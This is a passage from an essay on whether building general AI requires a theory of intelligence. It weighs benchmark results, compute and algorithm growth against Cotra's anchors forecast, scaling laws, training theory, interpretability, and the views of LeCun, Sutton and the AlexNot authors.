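The robot result bears most directly on Sutton's lesson. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that the model beat most AI systems built to control robots. An Anthropic employee commented that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too". That may be premature, since the comparison was Anthropic's own and the robot was simulated. Many specialised robot controllers are also trained networks, so the result mainly favours broad training over narrow training and is weaker evidence that computation beats built-in understanding.

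### What the scores leave open

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, and most of life has neither. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers warn that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. A company could also train a model on thousands of similar games, even if the model never saw the test games.

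A test score can't settle the builder's question either, because it doesn't show how the makers achieved it. If a company had discovered a general theory of intelligence and kept it secret, its scores would rise too.

New mathematics comes closer to what Deutsch and Thomas ask for, because the answers can't be in the training data. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than three years. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

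If that account is right, a system whose makers have no published theory of creativity helped to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics. But a person took part, and a fair test would have to establish how much he steered the work. Mathematics also provides a perfect check on every attempt, which Byrnes thinks law and military strategy lack. Success in those fields would be better evidence that search can work without a theory.

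### Why the anchors forecast was too slow

Cotra's 2020 forecast, which put transformative AI around the 2050s, assumed that progress would follow computation. In a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the forecast's assumptions with later measurements. The main quantity is effective computation, the raw computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it.

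| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computation | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The forecast's figure of 2.8 is derived from its other two figures. Effective computation grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, roughly three times the 3.6 that the forecast assumed. Better algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 of that difference, and extra raw computation for 1.3. Over five years, the forecast rate would multiply effective computation by about 600, and the actual rate by about 140,000.

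Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source found that by 2019 a network needed 44 times less computation than in 2012 to recognise pictures equally well, or about 1.7 times less each year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because nobody could yet train such a system and improve it directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, its estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

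Alexander concludes that Cotra was right to expect smooth, measurable progress. But if most of her error was about algorithms, human ideas mattered more than her forecast assumed. That could support the view that theory comes first, if theory produced the better algorithms.

### Did the better algorithms come from theory?

In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Using small-scale experiments and a survey of other research, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of that came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows as computation increases. The gains from better algorithms therefore depend partly on having enough computation to use them.

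The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 had engineering reasons for their design, which didn't depend on a theory of how people think. Earlier language networks read one word after another, which wastes hardware that can do many calculations at once. The transformer processes all the words of a training text together and lets each one draw on any earlier word. The researchers tested it on translation.

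Another large gain came from measurement. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per piece of text, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model has to train on less text. Their results suggested that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion as the budget grows. They then trained a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion pieces of text, and it outperformed a model with 280 billion weights trained on 300 billion pieces. Each model took between 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

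Theory led to at least one useful method. The best step size for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and finding it by trial on a large network takes a lot of computation. Greg Yang and colleagues studied what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide, and worked out how to scale a network's settings so that the best ones for a small network stay nearly the best for a large one. In 2022 they chose the settings for a model with 6.7 billion weights by running tests on one with 40 million. The tests took 7% as much computation as training the larger model.

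So theory has helped, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say that engineers still train networks with methods found "largely through trial and error". They are arguing for the importance of theory, so they have reason to play down trial and error. They cite as precedents the steam engine and the aeroplane, which were built before much of the theory behind them was developed.

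### The laws that engineers use

The most useful regularities are scaling laws, which describe how the error within one family of networks falls as a power of network size, of the amount of training data and of computation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the error of language models was roughly proportional to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where *C* is the computation. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. Later versions of the law add a minimum error, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

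An engineer can train several small models, fit a curve to their errors and predict the error of a much larger model before paying to train it. This is useful, but nobody can yet reliably work out the curve's exponent from the data and the design of the network. Simon and colleagues compare such scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described the orbits before Newton explained them.

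Theorists have explained some parts of training better than this. In the earlier example of a single weight *w* with error (*w* − 3)², the slope is 2(*w* − 3), so a step of size *η* multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − 2*η*. With *η* = 0.1, the distance shrinks by a fifth each time. With *η* = 1.1, it is multiplied by −1.2, so each step overshoots by more than the last and training never settles. In general, steps of size *η* are stable only where the curvature of the error is below 2/*η*.

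In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when each step uses all the training data, the sharpest curvature in a real network typically rises to about this limit, 2/*η*, and stays there without training blowing up. Theorists have since explained much of why it stays there. As the weights begin to swing back and forth across a narrow valley, the swings push them towards places where the valley is wider. Why the curvature rises to the limit in realistic networks is still unclear.

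According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track AI progress. Perplexity converts the average training error into a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Like a scaling law, perplexity measures improvement without explaining it.

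### A theory of the search and a theory of what it finds

All these laws describe training. An engineer could know them perfectly and still not know how the trained network solves a problem, just as someone who understands natural selection may not know how a bat uses sonar.

Simon and colleagues hope that their theory, which they call learning mechanics, will also cover general features of the finished network. One such feature is already known. When a network learns to sort pictures into classes, its internal descriptions of the pictures in each class often end up in a tight cluster, with the clusters spaced as evenly as possible. With three classes, the clusters form an equilateral triangle. Training produces this same pattern for cats and lorries, so it doesn't explain how the network recognises a cat.

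Mechanistic interpretability takes trained networks apart to explain how they work. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The network turned each number into angles and combined them using rules from trigonometry. Nobody had designed this method, but people could understand it afterwards. No one has a comparably complete account of a large language model.

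Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. Sutton makes a similar division in his 2019 essay. He calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and argues that engineers should build in only the methods that can discover them. If he is right, any compact theory of intelligence would have to be about learning.

A general theory of intelligence would have to explain why reducing a model's error in predicting text makes it better at mathematics or unfamiliar games. Scaling laws also hold for networks whose behavior no one would call intelligent. Without an explanation of how error relates to ability, engineers can predict their next model's error more reliably than what it will be able to do.

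### What human writing supplies

Language models learn from trillions of examples of intelligent behaviour, whereas natural selection began with none. People with evolved brains wrote those examples, using languages and methods that culture had built up over thousands of years. The models therefore inherit much of what evolution and culture produced, so they are a poor test of whether search can create intelligence from nothing.

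The largest published estimate for training one model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is about 500 times Cotra's estimate for one human brain over 32 years. The evolution anchor, which covers all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, is 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 200 trillion times the training estimate. If raw computation kept growing at the measured rate of 3.6 times a year, the largest training runs would reach the evolution anchor in another 26 years. Effective computation is growing faster, but this doesn't shorten the time much, because algorithms that learn more efficiently from text need not make it easier to evolve a brain from a worm.

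The evolution anchor estimates the computation used by the whole search, while a language model starts with records left by minds that the search had already produced. We therefore can't conclude that the anchor was 200 trillion times too high. Writing those records also took a lot of computation. If people spent one second on each of 15 trillion tokens, about the amount in Llama 3's training data, and a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOPS, the writing took 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 30 times the largest training run, without counting anything the writers had to learn first.

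Testing a system on new problems reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it. Astra could not have copied the solutions to ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, but it could have learned from people how to test a guess and keep useful notes. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, though its programmers gave it the rules of Go and a perfect record of who had won.

An informative experiment would be to train a model only on text from before 1900 and see whether it could work out relativity from the evidence available then. If it succeeded, it would not have merely inherited the answer, though it would still have inherited the methods of science. To remove that help too, engineers would have to train a system entirely on its own experience in a rich world, and nobody has produced a general intelligence that way.

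Training on human-written text seriously weakens the claim that AI has repeated evolution's success, but it lends little support to the claim that builders need a theory. The people who wrote the text supplied examples, which models learned to use through gradient descent, but they didn't supply a general theory of intelligence either.

### Those who expect a missing idea

Yann LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks, thinks language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence, because they lack something that more text can't provide. He has often compared their training data with a child's. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes per second, the child has taken in around 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Yet the child has hardly read anything and has learned mostly about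 the physical world.

LeCun's proposed remedy is a system that learns to predict an abstract description of what will happen in the world, rather than every pixel. It can't work out from a video exactly how each leaf on a tree will move, so it should learn to ignore the leaves and predict where the car is going. He would still train this system by gradient descent, so the idea he thinks is missing is a better design for the learner, which is much less than the theory of creativity that Deutsch asks for. The gains on RoboDojo count somewhat against LeCun's view, but a simulated robot on a bench meets few of the surprises that a child does.

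Sutton thinks the missing part is learning that continues throughout a system's life. When Patel argued that researchers should try to explain what makes humans special, because no other animal can go to the Moon, Sutton replied that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, because language is a thin layer on top. AI systems can now do mathematics that almost no person can, yet they lack a kind of learning that all mammals have, so their abilities don't develop in the order that evolution followed. It is hard to tell from this whether they are missing something essential or are developing by another route.

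A prediction that something is missing is hard to refute unless it specifies what systems will fail to do without it. Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to overtake the trends behind Cotra's forecast. In his retrospective, Alexander finds that no such change had happened by February 2026. The closest was the discovery around 2024 that models do better when they use more computation on each answer, but he considers it too small to count.

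In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger try to show what deep learning lacks by building a system without it. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network. It uses evolutionary search, guided by rules about things like objects and shapes, to find short programs that reproduce a set of examples. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles, for $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger could study the public tasks while they designed the program, so it might do worse on hidden ones.

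The best language models solve far more of these puzzles, but AlexNot needs only 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor, and people can read every step of its reasoning. A few principles about thinking replaced a great deal of training, at least for small coloured grids. Case and Danger don't want the field to abandon neural networks. They got a better result, 31.53% on a contest leaderboard, by combining AlexNot with a neural system that had won the previous year.
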